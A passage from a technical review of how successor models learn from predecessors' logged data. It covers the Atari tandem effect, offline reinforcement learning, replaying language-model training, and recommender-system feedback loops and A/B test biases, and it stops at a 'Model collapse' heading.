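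Hardt examines the same kind of mixing for an idealized learner that reproduces its training data perfectly. If each round uses only new data, 20 percent of it from people, an initial error shrinks by 20 percent per round and falls to about a tenth of its original size in ten rounds. If the developer keeps all earlier data, as Taori and Hashimoto do, the error after t rounds shrinks only in proportion to t^(−0.2), because the growing pool of old data dilutes each new human contribution. The same reduction then takes on the order of 100,000 rounds. Both results assume unlimited data in every round. With finite samples, rare outputs can also disappear from one generation to the next, which is part of what researchers call model collapse.

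Taori and Hashimoto list three simplifications in their setup, all of which matter for language models. They assume that the inputs stay the same, but people ask different questions once they know what a model can do. They leave out changes in human writing that are unrelated to the model. They also assume that the model's outputs enter the data unselected, although users and developers choose what to post and keep. Suppose a model gives equal numbers of flattering and blunt replies, and users are twice as likely to post the flattering ones. If each new model learns only from the posts and matches their proportions exactly, the share of flattering replies will rise to two thirds in the next model and four fifths in the one after. Calibration does not prevent this drift, because it comes from people's choices and not from errors in training.

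## Experiments in games and simulated control

Most of the theory so far assumes small tables or known features, so it doesn't establish how a neural network behaves when it learns from another system's log. Researchers can test this in video games and simulated robots, where trials take few resources and a bad policy harms nobody.

### Two agents, one stream of experience

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of agents on Atari games. In each pair, an active agent learns by playing the game, and a passive agent with the same architecture learns from the same batches of the active agent's experience, in the same order. The passive agent plays only in tests, which it doesn't learn from. The agents start with different random weights, and only the active one chooses the actions in the data. The design follows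 a 1963 experiment by Held and Hein, who linked the movements of two young animals so that both saw the same things but only one could steer. Only the animal that steered developed adequate vision.

The agents use Double DQN, in which a network estimates the *value* of each action, the future score it leads to. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, apart from an occasional random move. Training lasts 200 million steps of play.

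Across 57 games, the passive agent generally did much worse than the active one, even though the active agent had learned to play from the same data. Ostrovski and colleagues call this the *tandem effect*. After 100 million steps, the two agents disagreed about the best action in more than 75 percent of situations, averaged over the games. They tended to give similar values to the actions the active agent usually took, but differed more on other actions. Disagreement didn't always hurt performance. The passive agent did well in Pong, which has only three actions, and these often have no lasting consequence.

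Different starting weights can't be the whole explanation, because the effect also appeared in a *forked* version of the experiment. The researchers trained one agent partway, froze it and made a copy. The frozen agent kept playing, and the copy trained on the record of that play, so its data came from the same policy it started with. The copy's play still deteriorated rapidly in all but the easiest games. A shop that kept training January's assistant on January's log would be doing something similar.

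### Why the passive agent fails

Ostrovski and colleagues trace the failure to *extrapolation error*, a wrong estimate for actions or situations that the data barely cover. Suppose jumping is worth 10 points in some situation and ducking is worth 6, and the log contains almost nothing but jumps. Training keeps the estimate for jumping near 10. The estimate for ducking can drift, because both estimates depend on shared network weights and each update for jumping may change it. If it drifts up to 11, the agent will duck. An active agent then scores 6 and trains on that result, which pulls the estimate back down, but a passive agent's mistake never enters the data, so its estimate stays wrong.

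One possible cause was *bootstrapping*, the use of a network's own estimates in its training targets. As in Rashidinejad and colleagues' algorithm, an action's value includes the estimated value of what follows, so an overestimate in one situation can spread to the situations that lead to it. To test this, the researchers gave the passive agent the active agent's targets, so that both networks received identical inputs and targets. The passive agent no longer overestimated values relative to the active one, but most of the performance gap remained.

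They also removed bootstrapping altogether in the forked version, training the copy to predict the scores that the frozen agent went on to achieve. Its predictions became accurate on the log, but its play still collapsed. The driving models that de Haan and colleagues discussed showed the same mismatch between accuracy on the log and performance. Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) repeated both designs in *An empirical study of implicit regularization in deep offline RL* and also found a large gap with either of two optimizers. In most games, however, the forked copy declined less when it learned from actual scores than when it used bootstrapping.

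Insufficient training wasn't the cause either, since extra updates on the same data made the passive agent worse. Changes to the data had these effects:

| Change | Effect on the passive agent |
|---|---|
| Active agent makes more random moves | Smaller gap |
| Game sometimes ignores a move and repeats the last one | Little change |
| Passive agent draws on a longer history of play | Slower decline, but still a large gap |
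| 10 to 20 percent of the data come from its own play | Much smaller gap |
| 50 percent of the data come from its own play | No gap |

Random moves add rare actions to the logs, whereas a game that repeats the last move adds randomness without adding new actions. Random moves also lower the active agent's score, which makes it easier to match, so the first result should be interpreted with some care. But more random moves also helped in the forked version, where the frozen agent's skill was fixed before the randomness changed.

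The network matters as well as the data. When the two agents shared the first four of their five layers and only the active agent trained those layers, the passive agent performed as well as the active one. The passive agent trained only the last layer, which left it less freedom to generalize wrongly. In small control tasks, the performance gap between the two agents was smaller with wider networks and larger with deeper ones.

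Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that the failure comes from combining a flexible network with a fixed distribution of data. They conjecture that deep reinforcement learning is "unstable on (almost) any fixed data distribution" unless something strongly restrains the learner. The experiments support this for value-based agents, mostly variants of DQN, but don't establish it for every method.

### Logs that were enough

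In 2020, Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi obtained strong results on Atari with agents that learned entirely from logs. Ostrovski and colleagues suspect that the amount of data explains the difference between those agents and their own passive agent. Agarwal's agents could learn from all 200 million *transitions* (records of a single step) in a full training run, while the passive agent had only the latest million available at any moment. A full run includes clumsy early play and skilled late play, so its log records what happens after many bad actions. The explanation is plausible but only partly tested, because the longer histories that Ostrovski and colleagues tried mostly delayed the passive agent's decline.

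Other learners succeed with less data because they stay close to the behavior in the log. Matsushima, Furuta and colleagues (2020) developed one called BREMEN in *Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization*. It trains several networks to predict what a simulated robot will do next, and another to imitate the policy that produced the log. It then improves the imitation network on simulated experience from the prediction networks, with a limit on the KL divergence to keep each update small.

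They compared BREMEN with plain imitation and with BRAC, a method that penalizes departures from the logged behavior but has no prediction networks. The logs came from partly trained agents. For HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the average scores were:

| Transitions in the log | Policy that produced the log | Imitation | BRAC | BREMEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 4,126 | 4,281 | 7,192 | 8,055 |
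| 100,000 | 4,066 | 4,266 | 2,505 | 6,095 |
| 50,000 | 4,138 | 4,230 | −597 | 5,823 |

A successor can therefore far outperform its predecessor without any live trials, but the choice of method is critical when the log is short. HalfCheetah is also a favorable case. On Ant, a four-legged robot, BREMEN scored 1,347 with 50,000 transitions, barely more than the 1,270 scored by imitation.

These successes are compatible with the tandem effect. The passive Atari agents had narrow data and nothing to stop them from choosing actions whose values they had guessed. A broad log makes such guesses rarer, and both pessimism and methods like BREMEN make agents act on them less often.

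### Learning in five to ten deployments

Matsushima and colleagues also used BREMEN to learn from scratch, starting with a policy that moved at random. They deployed each policy for 100,000 or 200,000 steps, added the results to the log, and trained the next policy offline. On four simulated robots, this produced successful policies in 5 to 10 deployments. SAC, a standard online method, deploys an updated policy after every step and needed 100,000 to 500,000 deployments. SAC and three other methods often made almost no progress when limited to BREMEN's deployment schedule.

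Without that limit, SAC learned more than BREMEN from the same number of steps, so BREMEN needs fewer deployments but more data.

The worst-case bounds on the number of deployments grow with the length of an episode, and these episodes lasted up to 1,000 steps. But a robot's physics stays the same throughout an episode, so a model that predicts the early steps well is also useful for the later ones. Conversations are less regular in this way. Matsushima and colleagues also assumed that the learner knew the reward for every situation, including simulated ones, whereas a shop can't compute a customer's satisfaction like that.

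### Which added data close the gap

An agent that learns how its surroundings work might be expected to depend less on whose behavior it observed, because the same physical laws apply to everyone. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, tested this with DreamerV3. This method learns a *world model*, a network that predicts the results of actions, and trains its policy entirely on the model's predictions. They compared three agents on 31 tasks in robot control and simple games:

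- The active agent collected its own data.
- The tandem agent received the active agent's training batches in their original order.
- The passive agent could sample from the active agent's complete log from the start.

The tandem and passive agents generally did worse than the active one. In a maze, only the active agent reached the goal. The median number of logged visits to places on its final route was 650, compared with 54.5 for the passive agent and 37 for the tandem agent. The other two agents had found routes that looked good in the world model's predictions, but those predictions were poor in places the log barely covered. When the researchers gave the tandem agent an exact copy of the active agent's world model throughout training, its performance gap with the active agent almost disappeared in some tasks but stayed large in others.

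Passive agents trained only on the second half of the active agent's experience, which the researchers treated as expert data, did worse than those trained on the full log. A developer that keeps only its model's best conversations could be discarding the examples that show how to recover from a mistake, or at least which actions to avoid.

Data from deliberate exploration helped. An active agent sought out situations where several prediction networks disagreed, and passive agents then trained on the resulting log. In some tasks, these passive agents matched an agent that had trained online for the task. In harder tasks, such as making a four-legged robot run, an active agent that only explored spent too much time on irrelevant behavior. A mixture of task reward and exploration bonus worked better there, but the best mixture varied by task.

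The passive agents also generally recovered the active agent's performance when 10 percent of their data came from their own actions. That share is close to the 10 to 20 percent that substantially helped the Atari agents. The researchers then let the agent collect data only when the world model's error on its test runs exceeded 1.35 times the error on logged runs. This reduced the average share to about 6 percent, with 9.8 percent for a difficult object-moving task and 0.5 percent for Space Invaders. These figures exclude the test runs, which also required live interaction. The agent also collected its data throughout training, as its policy changed, whereas a shop that lets a finished candidate serve 10 percent of its customers for a month would get only one batch of corrections.

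Agents can also learn from a log how to explore. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, 2023) reports that agents trained to imitate experts learned to experiment first and then use what they had found. They could do this with causal links that never appeared in their training data, as long as they could act when tested.

### Replaying a language model's training

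The Atari results show that the source of the data can be enough to cause failure, but not that a language model trained on its predecessor's log will fail. The game agents started from random weights and learned a value for every action, whereas a language model starts with broad knowledge, and methods such as GRPO adjust the probabilities of its replies without estimating a value for each one.

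Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran a close equivalent of the tandem experiment in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning and saved every reply. Then they reset the model to its original weights and repeated the same updates on the saved replies, in the same order. With exact arithmetic, this would reproduce the first run. In practice, accuracy on a mathematics test rose and then fell almost to zero by step 100. When they added importance weights for each token, accuracy followed that of the first run until about step 600 of 1,000 and then dropped sharply.

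Their explanation concerns a term that is normally harmless. For a reply y to a problem x, the update moves the model in the direction

(r − p) × ∇ log π(y | x)

where r is 1 for a correct reply and 0 for a wrong one, and p is the share of replies to that problem that are correct. Subtracting p reduces noise, and its average effect is zero if the model in training wrote the replies. If a slightly different model wrote them, the subtraction pushes the model in training away from the one that wrote the log. Tiny numerical differences are enough to start this, and each push increases the next.

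Imitation avoids the problem because it makes the model being trained more like the one that produced the data. Sheng and colleagues trained the original model to reproduce all the saved replies, right and wrong, with one update per batch and no rewards. Its accuracy on four tests stayed close to the original run's, with average gaps of 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points. The later batches came from a better model, so the improvement was already present in the replies. When the researchers reversed the order of the batches, accuracy on one test rose from 57 to 70 percent in the first 100 updates, then fell back to 57 as the batches came from earlier in the original run.

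Training on the last batch alone was often enough to nearly match the fully trained model. On a set of logic puzzles, repeated training on that batch cut the starting model's gap from 71.9 points to 0.9. A smaller model needed the last 50 batches to get equally close. Imitation can therefore reproduce a predecessor's skill from little data, but the predecessor had to discover that skill through live trials. More generally, *PCL-Reasoner-V1.5* (2026) recommends learning from fixed data for models that already perform well, and warns that the best examples in the data usually limit the result.

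Replaying reinforcement learning updates doesn't always end in collapse. In *Replay, Don't Resample*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained three expert models, one each for mathematics, search and database queries, then trained a single student on the experts' logs. The student scored 57.7 on average with the original updates in their original order, and 54.6 with the batches shuffled. The experts averaged 59.3, each in its own field. The original order helped because the student improved along with the experts and stayed close to the policies that had generated each batch. However, the training used importance ratios and ended after 300 steps, when Sheng and colleagues' importance-weighted replay was also still working.

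Order may matter less with other training rules. In *REGEN*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) pooled the logs of three specialist models without regard to order, balanced the successes and failures, and limited the weight of failed replies that the student was unlikely to write. The student matched the accuracy of a more compute-intensive method in which the specialists judge the student's new replies.

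In those two studies, the logs record a whole course of training, during which the models were improving. A deployed assistant's log usually comes from one fixed model, which is closer to what Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, tested at Meta. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs of better and worse replies, and varied how often the current version of the model replaced the one writing the replies:

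| Source of the replies | Mathematics test (% correct) | Chat test (% win rate) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 47.4 | 27.3 |
| Starting model only | 53.7 | 53.2 |
| New version every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 |
| New version every step | 58.7 | 83.1 |

Training on the starting model's replies achieved slightly more than half of the available gain in mathematics and slightly less than half in chat, with no collapse like the one in Atari. Replacing the model with a new version every 100 steps matched continuous updating in mathematics but made training unstable in chat. In chat, replacing it every 10 steps meant up to 150 versions in a run of 1,500 steps. A company that releases one version a month would take more than 12 years to deploy that many.

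A successor may also start from a different base model than its predecessor. In *CroCo* (2026), EuroLLM-9B learned from preferences between replies written by a smaller model, aya-3B. Its scores rose by at most 1.7 points, often not at all, and did not match those of the version trained on EuroLLM-9B's own replies.

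## Recommender systems in simulation and in live tests

Recommender systems choose which videos, products or songs people see, and companies have long retrained them on people's reactions because they have little alternative. A game agent can learn from millions of practice games, but Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, found no realistic way to simulate YouTube's users. YouTube has to recommend a video to a real person to learn how they react, so its models learn mostly from reactions to earlier models' choices. Recommenders therefore have the longest record of successors trained on their predecessors' logs, including live tests on very large numbers of people.

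### Clicks depend on what people see

People can only click on what appears on their screens. If a music service offers only pop to someone who loves jazz, its log will show no interest in jazz. This is *exposure bias*, the recommender's version of poor coverage. Logs also have *position bias*, because people look at the top of a list more often than at the rest.

A common model of position bias multiplies two probabilities:

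P(click) = P(the item is relevant) × P(the user looks at that position)

Suppose the shop's website lists a lamp first and a chair fifth. The lamp suits 10 percent of customers and the chair suits 20 percent. All customers look at the first position, but only 40 percent look as far as the fifth. The lamp therefore gets clicks from 10 percent of customers and the chair from 8 percent, so a new model trained on clicks will keep the lamp on top. Dividing each click rate by the probability that a customer looked at that position gives the correct figures of 10 and 20 percent.

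Engineers can measure those probabilities by swapping items at random, but this uses up live traffic. Petrov, Murtagh and Nagesh (2025), in *LLMs for estimating positional bias in logged interaction data*, instead estimated them from logs at the travel site Viator. For 8,439 logged searches, they had a language model score how well each result matched the search, then compared results with the same score in different positions. If results that score 80 get clicks 10 percent of the time in first place and 4 percent in fifth, customers look at fifth place 40 percent as often. Viator shows results in a grid, and the estimates revealed patterns that a simple rule would miss. In the second row, for example, customers looked at the fourth result about 10 percent more often than at the third.

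The method assumes that the language model's score captures all the information about relevance that Viator's ranking system uses. If the ranking system also uses a customer's past bookings, it will rank suitable trips higher for reasons the score doesn't reflect, and the method will count some of that relevance as an effect of position. Petrov and colleagues found nearly identical results for high, medium and low scores, which is somewhat reassuring. A ranking model trained with their correction matched the existing one on the standard measure and did about 2 percent better on a measure that gives more weight to bookings from far down the list. Both results come from logged bookings, and the live test was still to come.

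### Simulated users who become too alike

Real logs don't reveal what people would have chosen from a different list. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, therefore simulated communities of 100 users in which they knew how much each user would enjoy each item. Ten new items arrive at every step, and each user consumes one item they haven't had before. Users can judge, on average, 98 percent of an item's value in advance. They choose the item with the highest

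known value × rank^(−0.8)

where rank is the item's position in the recommended list. To win against the first item, the tenth has to be worth about 6.3 times as much.

They compared four kinds of recommender:

- Popularity ranking gives everyone the same list, with the most consumed items first.
- Content filtering matches the attributes of items to each user's tastes.
- Matrix factorization infers a few hidden dimensions of taste from past choices.
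- Social filtering relies on the choices of a user's friends.

They also included a random order and an ideal order based on the true values. In one version, users chose among new items for 50 steps, and the researchers then trained each recommender once and ran it for 50 more. In the other, they trained each recommender after 10 steps and retrained it at each of the remaining 90.

To measure homogeneity, the researchers paired each user with the most similar other user and divided the number of items both had consumed by the number at least one of them had consumed. People with similar tastes should like some of the same things, so the researchers compared this overlap with the overlap under the ideal order. When the recommenders were trained only once, users became slightly more alike than under the ideal order, but the excess soon disappeared. With repeated training, the excess kept growing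 for every recommender except the random one, without a matching gain in the value users received. Among randomly paired users, popularity ranking increased the overlap most and content filtering least.

Users with more excess overlap generally received less value, but the overlap may not have caused the loss. A recommender that represents unusual tastes poorly could push users with those tastes towards the majority's items and also serve them badly. Overlap between users also differs from concentration on a few hits. Matrix factorization and content filtering produced about the same overlap, but matrix factorization distributed consumption less evenly across items.

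The comparison of single and repeated training does not fully isolate the effect of retraining, because the recommenders trained once had five times as much start-up data and could recommend only items that existed when they were trained. Their influence may have faded partly because users had already consumed the best of those items. The size of the effects also depends on how the simulated users behave. These recommenders influence choices only through the order of the list, so if users ignored the order, all the recommenders would lead to the same choices. Chaney and colleagues report that their results held under other assumptions about the effect of rank, but they kept tastes fixed and made every user consume something at every step.

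### Popularity by accident

Burghardt and Lerman (2021), in *Emergent Instabilities in Algorithmic Feedback Loops*, tested whether the same items become popular each time a simulation is run. They had 4,000 simulated users and 200 items. At each step, a matrix factorization model recommends one item to each user, who accepts it with probability

β + (1 − β) × match

where the match depends on the user's tastes and the item's features, and β is the chance of accepting regardless of the match. The researchers then retrain the model on all the choices so far. At the start, it has seen only 0.1 percent of the possible pairs of users and items, or about four reactions per item.

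When the model always recommended the item with the highest predicted chance of success, an item could be a hit in one run and a failure in another. An item's popularity halfway through the simulation was also a poor guide to how many users would accept it if everyone received it. Sometimes recommending a random item made popularity more consistent between runs and closer to real preferences. Users also accepted more items, because the model learned more from a varied log. The greedy learner in the two-strategy example got stuck for a similar reason, after a few unlucky early trials.

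The benefit of randomness varied with the users' behavior. When β differed for every user-item pair, a model with a few taste dimensions couldn't capture most of the variation. Random recommendations still helped, but the gain in accepted items was very small. Higher values of β made popularity less stable, because users then accept good and bad items at more similar rates.

Every user in this simulation eventually receives every item, so the accidents affect only which items come first. On a platform with millions of videos, a user would never receive most of them, which could make early accidents matter more. But people's judgment may limit the problem. Burghardt and Lerman cite earlier research on rankings that are the same for everyone, including a 2006 experiment by Salganik, Dodds and Watts. In that research, the best items usually became the most popular and the worst the least popular,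 while the success of the rest was hard to predict.

### Offline tests that favor the old system's likeness

Before a live test, engineers usually check how well a new model predicts logged reactions it was not trained on. This check favors models that prefer the same items as the deployed one, because those are the items with recorded reactions. Chaney and colleagues warn that the same bias affects published research. The popular MovieLens data set comes from a site that recommends films by collaborative filtering, so it probably favors such methods.

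Jadidinejad and colleagues measured the problem on two data sets for which people had also rated randomly chosen items. In the Yahoo! music data, 5,400 of the 15,400 users each rated ten random songs. The table compares two models, BPR and MF, using nDCG, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a model places the songs a user liked nearer the top:

| Test data | Share of logged test ratings | BPR | MF |
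|---|---|---|---|
| All logged ratings | 100% | 0.270 | 0.266 |
| The five most-rated songs | 8% | 0.622 | 0.330 |
| The other 995 songs | 92% | 0.218 | 0.250 |
| Randomly chosen songs | – | 0.169 | 0.172 |

BPR scores higher than MF on the ordinary test because of five songs, but MF scores higher on the rest and on the random songs. In the MovieLens data, four films with 1 percent of the ratings were enough to change which of two other models scored higher. Jadidinejad and colleagues call this Simpson's paradox, although in textbook cases the same option does better in every group, and here each model does better in one. Which model is better depends on how much weight the most popular items should have.

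They then ranked 104 models by each kind of test and compared the rankings with those from the random items. The table shows the rank correlations converted into the percentage of model pairs that each test put in the right order, ignoring ties, where guessing would give 50.

| Test | Yahoo! music | Coat shopping |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test on logged ratings | 81 | 60 |
| Importance weighting with estimated propensities | 82 | 61 |
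| Separate scores for popular and other items, weighted by number of ratings | 86 | 64 |
| Leaving out the five most-rated items | 86 | 75 |

Importance weighting brought no significant improvement. The researchers had to estimate the propensities from each item's popularity, so the propensity for a given item was the same for every user. Leaving out the most popular items worked at least as well as the researchers' own method of separate scores, but not for every purpose. When only the first five recommended songs counted, leaving out the most popular items reduced the share of correctly ordered pairs in the Yahoo! data from 80 to 70 percent.

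The Coat data come from 290 crowdworkers who each rated 24 coats they chose and 16 random ones. The bias in the data therefore comes at least partly from what people chose to rate, and a deployed recommender may have contributed little to it. The Yahoo! result is closer to what a company with a log would face, and in that result the ordinary test put about one pair in five in the wrong order.

### Correcting for the old recommender at YouTube

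Chen and colleagues put the theory of off-policy correction into practice on YouTube. Their model was one of several that proposed videos for the home page and for the panel beside each video, and a separate system made the final ranking. YouTube continuously retrained the model on logs less than a day old, which came from the model's own recommendations and those of other recommenders.

A small simulation shows the reason for correcting for the old recommender's choices. Ten items earn rewards from 1 to 10, and the old recommender shows the worst item most often (18 percent of the time) and the best least often (2 percent), earning 4 on average. A new policy that learns from the log without correction chooses each item in proportion to its reward multiplied by how often the old recommender showed it. It therefore chooses the best and worst items equally often, 4.5 percent of the time each,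 and earns 5.5 on average. With importance weighting, the new policy learns to choose the best item every time and earns 10.

YouTube's log didn't include propensities. The team had no control over many of the recommenders behind it, and some always made the same choice in the same situation. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a second output of their network to predict which video the whole mixture of recommenders would show each user. They trained it on every recommended video, including those that nobody clicked, and used its estimates as the propensities in the importance weights. Influences that the network doesn't receive as inputs can still distort the result. The weights also don't account for how a recommendation changes the situations that follow. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) extends the correction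 by multiplying the ratios for several consecutive recommendations.

A second correction deals with lists. If the system draws K videos from a policy that gives a video probability π, the chance that the video appears in the list is 1 − (1 − π)^K. To improve the whole list, training multiplies each update by

K × (1 − π)^(K−1)

With K = 16, this factor is almost 16 for a video with a probability of 0.1 percent, about 3 at 10 percent and less than 0.1 at 30 percent. Training therefore raises a good video's probability quickly until the video is likely to appear, then slows, which leaves some probability for other videos. In a simulation with two good items and eight poor ones, the standard correction gave nearly all the probability to the best item, while the list correction divided most of it between the two good ones.

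The live tests gave these results:

| Change | Compared with | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling some recommendations at random | Always showing the likeliest videos | No significant change in viewing time |
| Adding logs of sampled recommendations to training | Training without them | Viewing time +0.07% |
| Importance weighting | Weighting by reward only | No significant change in viewing time, videos viewed +0.53% |
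| List correction | Importance weighting alone | Viewing time +0.85%, videos viewed −0.16% |
| Raising the limit on weights from about 20 to about 148 | Limit of about 20 | Viewing time −0.52% |

Importance weighting nearly tripled the share of the model's proposals that came from outside the most frequently proposed videos. Chen and colleagues interpret the 0.53 percent increase in videos viewed as a sign that users enjoyed the service more, but this is weak evidence, because the number of videos viewed fell when the list correction increased viewing time. The clearest gain came from matching the training to the way the page presents videos. The last result shows the practical drawback of large importance weights.

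Rawat notes that the effects can't be added because each improved system became the control for the next test. The test groups were also small, so in the tests of the corrections, the new model learned almost entirely from the old model's log. These figures show how well a successor learned from its predecessor, but not how the successor's own log affected later models.

### What exploration costs and what it is worth

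Chen and colleagues ruled out exploring with completely random videos on YouTube because some would have been inappropriate. They filled part of the list with the videos the model rated highest and sampled the rest from other highly rated videos. This caused no measurable loss of viewing time. The gain of 0.07 percent came from a test in which only 5 percent of users supplied exploratory data.

A short test can miss most of the value of exploration, because a new video needs time to find an audience, while a user who is shown an unproven video may enjoy the service less right away. Su, Wang and colleagues studied this in *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023), using a Google short-video platform with billions of users.

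They first had to change how the test assigned users and videos. Suppose 5 percent of users get an exploring recommender, and they discover a good new video. The video's success enters the shared data, which leads the ordinary recommender to show it to everyone else. Both groups benefit, so the test shows no difference. The test also produces too little exploration, because with only 5 percent of users, each new video gets about a twentieth of the exploratory views it would get if everyone had the exploring recommender.

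Su and colleagues therefore divided the videos as well as the users. A group might contain 5 percent of users and 5 percent of videos, and its users saw recommendations only from its own videos. The researchers often put all of a creator's videos in the same group. The exploring system reserved some places for new or little-watched videos. Once a video had received enough positive reactions, it could no longer appear in those places, and the researchers counted only the reactions that came afterwards.

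With exploration, 119 percent more videos received over 100 of these later reactions within a week, and 58.5 percent more received over 1,000. Over three months, exploration raised the number of videos that passed 10,000 reactions by 48 percent, one million by 51 percent and 10 million by 54 percent. The weekly gap widened over time, which Su and colleagues attribute to creators in the exploring group making more videos that could find an audience.

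Having more successful videos doesn't necessarily make users more satisfied, so the researchers hid a random part of the catalog from some users for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and it fell further the more videos they hid and the longer the test lasted. This is only indirect evidence that a larger catalog is valuable. Hiding a random sample removes established favorites as well as new discoveries, so the harm may be larger than the benefit of exploration.

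Another of their experiments tested more directly how useful a predecessor's behavior is to its successor. They ran an exploring and a non-exploring recommender side by side and trained a separate model on each one's log. They then used both models in the same non-exploring system, so the only planned difference was the source of the training data. The model trained on the exploratory log was less uncertain in its predictions and satisfied users more, and its advantage grew over three months.

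They also tested a ranking system that explores by adding random variation to its scores, with more variation where it is less certain. In a six-week test on 0.3 percent of traffic, positive reactions to new videos rose 1.2 to 2.5 percent, depending on the videos' age, and the number of satisfied daily users increased. When the researchers divided both users and videos, the number of videos with over 100 later reactions in a week rose 5.3 percent. This gain was far smaller than the one from reserved places, but the researchers measured no loss for users.

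### When an A/B test shares its logs

In an *A/B test*, a company assigns users at random to two systems and compares the results. This makes the groups comparable, but the test can still favor the wrong system if both systems keep learning from a shared log. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) call this *symbiosis bias* in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*.

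The shop's strategies A and B settle 60 and 50 percent of complaints about damaged goods. Suppose the shop tests two learning systems: an exploring one that picks a strategy at random in one case out of ten, and a greedy one that always uses the strategy with the best record. If they share a log, both soon learn that A is better. The greedy system then settles 60 percent of cases and the exploring one 59.5 percent, because it still uses B in one case out of 20. But if the greedy system had to learn alone from five trials of each strategy, it would have about a 19 percent chance of getting stuck with B, which lowers its expected rate to 58.1 percent. This is below the exploring system's 59.5 percent, so a shop that relied on the shared-log test would replace the better system with the worse one.

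*Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) proves that this reversal occurs when a greedy learner shares data with any of several standard exploring algorithms. If each algorithm ran alone, the difference in their total rewards would grow in proportion to the number of users, T. The difference measured in the shared test has the wrong sign and grows only with log T. Going from 10,000 users to a million multiplies the true difference by 100 and the measured one by 1.5. But the shared test still identifies the better algorithm when the worse one does badly because it explores too much.

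Brennan and colleagues found signs of such leakage on a recommender that serves millions of people. The company randomly assigned whole countries to the old algorithm or to a new one that favored recent content. Among countries that kept the old algorithm, users engaged more with recent content in those where people had previously watched much the same content as users in countries that got the new one. This overlap wasn't assigned at random, so other similarities between the countries may have contributed. The finding also doesn't show how often such leakage makes a company choose the wrong system.

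The most direct remedy is to train each model only on its own users' data, as Su and colleagues did. But each model then has less data, and one may suffer more than the other, especially if the groups differ in size. Chen and colleagues dealt with this by dividing users into groups of 90, 5 and 5 percent. Each model learned from the large group and a different small one, so the two had equal amounts of data and differed only in the last 5 percent. This makes the comparison fair but weakens the effect it can detect.

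Si (2023), in *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*, keeps the shared log but trains a classifier to estimate the probability that each record came from each system, then uses those probabilities to weight the records for each model. This reduced the bias in simulations. Brennan and colleagues note that the probabilities may be hard to estimate in practice. They also consider assigning each cluster of similar users to one group, so that less data passes between groups. For companies that have to share data, Li and colleagues suggest treating it as a warning sign if overall results get worse as more users move to the apparent winner, because that system may have been benefiting from the other's exploration.

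### Language models trained on recommender logs

Some companies now train language models on recommender logs to combine the model's knowledge of films or products with records of what people chose. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Synthetic Data Enables the First Scaling Laws for LLMs in Recommendation*, argue that a language model will learn the log's exposure and position biases better than a simpler model would, then produce an even more biased log for its successor. They don't test this over successive rounds of training. They cite a recommender called PLUM, whose 3-billion-parameter version wasn't clearly better than its 900-million-parameter version, and they blame biased and repetitive logs. But they also describe the larger model as short of training data, which could explain the result without any bias.

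Researchers at Meta replaced the raw logs with synthetic histories. They built a network of related items from user behavior and generated sequences by moving at random from one item to the next. These sequences don't reproduce the order in which a page displayed the items, which removes position bias. When the researchers trained SASRec, a conventional recommender, on synthetic histories instead of real ones, its recall among the top 100 recommendations (the share of relevant items that appear there) was 130 percent higher. For language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, prediction error fell steadily as the amount of synthetic data grew.

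The comparison shows that the form of the data matters, but it can't show how much of the gain came from removing bias, because the synthetic histories also differ in other ways, such as variety. The synthetic histories also can't fully correct exposure bias. If the old recommender never showed an item to anyone, user behavior contains no evidence of how it relates to other items. A language model can guess from the item's description, but checking the guess still requires showing the item to users.

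### From catalogs to free text

Many people react to the same item in a recommender's catalog, whereas a support assistant writes a reply that may never occur again. The shop therefore can't count how often customers liked an exact reply, as YouTube counts views of a video. Its engineers have to group replies by what they do, such as offering a refund. The results for recommenders are most useful for decisions like whether to offer a refund, and less useful for how to word the reply.

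The findings on homogenization and accidental hits are the hardest to transfer because they depend on users choosing from a common list, where one person's choice moves an item up or down for others. A customer who receives a single reply has no list, so position bias has no direct equivalent. Exposure bias remains, because the customer can rate only the reply that arrived. But customers can also write that they would rather have, for example, a replacement parcel than a refund. The log then contains a hint about an action the assistant never took, but not what would have happened if it had.

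Su and colleagues' growth figures also depend on having a catalog, where an unknown video can reach millions of people and encourage its creator to make more, while a good reply to one customer doesn't spread that way. Their comparison of separate logs applies better to the shop's assistant. The shop could let one assistant occasionally offer alternatives, train one successor on its log and another on an equally large log from the usual assistant, and run both successors under the same rules. Any difference in results would estimate the benefit of the exploration.

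Symbiosis bias doesn't depend on what the actions are, so it can affect any two assistants that learn from each other's conversations during a test. If the engineers keep both assistants unchanged throughout, the comparison is sound, but it doesn't measure how useful each assistant's log is for training the next one.

Off-policy correction is harder to apply to whole replies than to recommended videos. YouTube needed only one ratio per video, and viewing time still fell when the limit on weights rose from about 20 to about 148. A reply's weight is the product of the ratios of all its tokens, so it can easily exceed such limits. The shop could apply YouTube's method to the choice between waiting, refunding and handing over, which needs only one ratio per decision, but it would need another way to judge how well each assistant words its replies.

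## Laboratory experiments on successive language models

Unlike a recommender, which chooses from a catalog that other people fill, a language model writes text that its successor may learn from. Researchers can run several generations quickly by having a small model generate text, training the next model on it, and repeating. Some of these experiments produce models that write garbled text, others produce much better models, and many produce almost no change.

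### Model collapse

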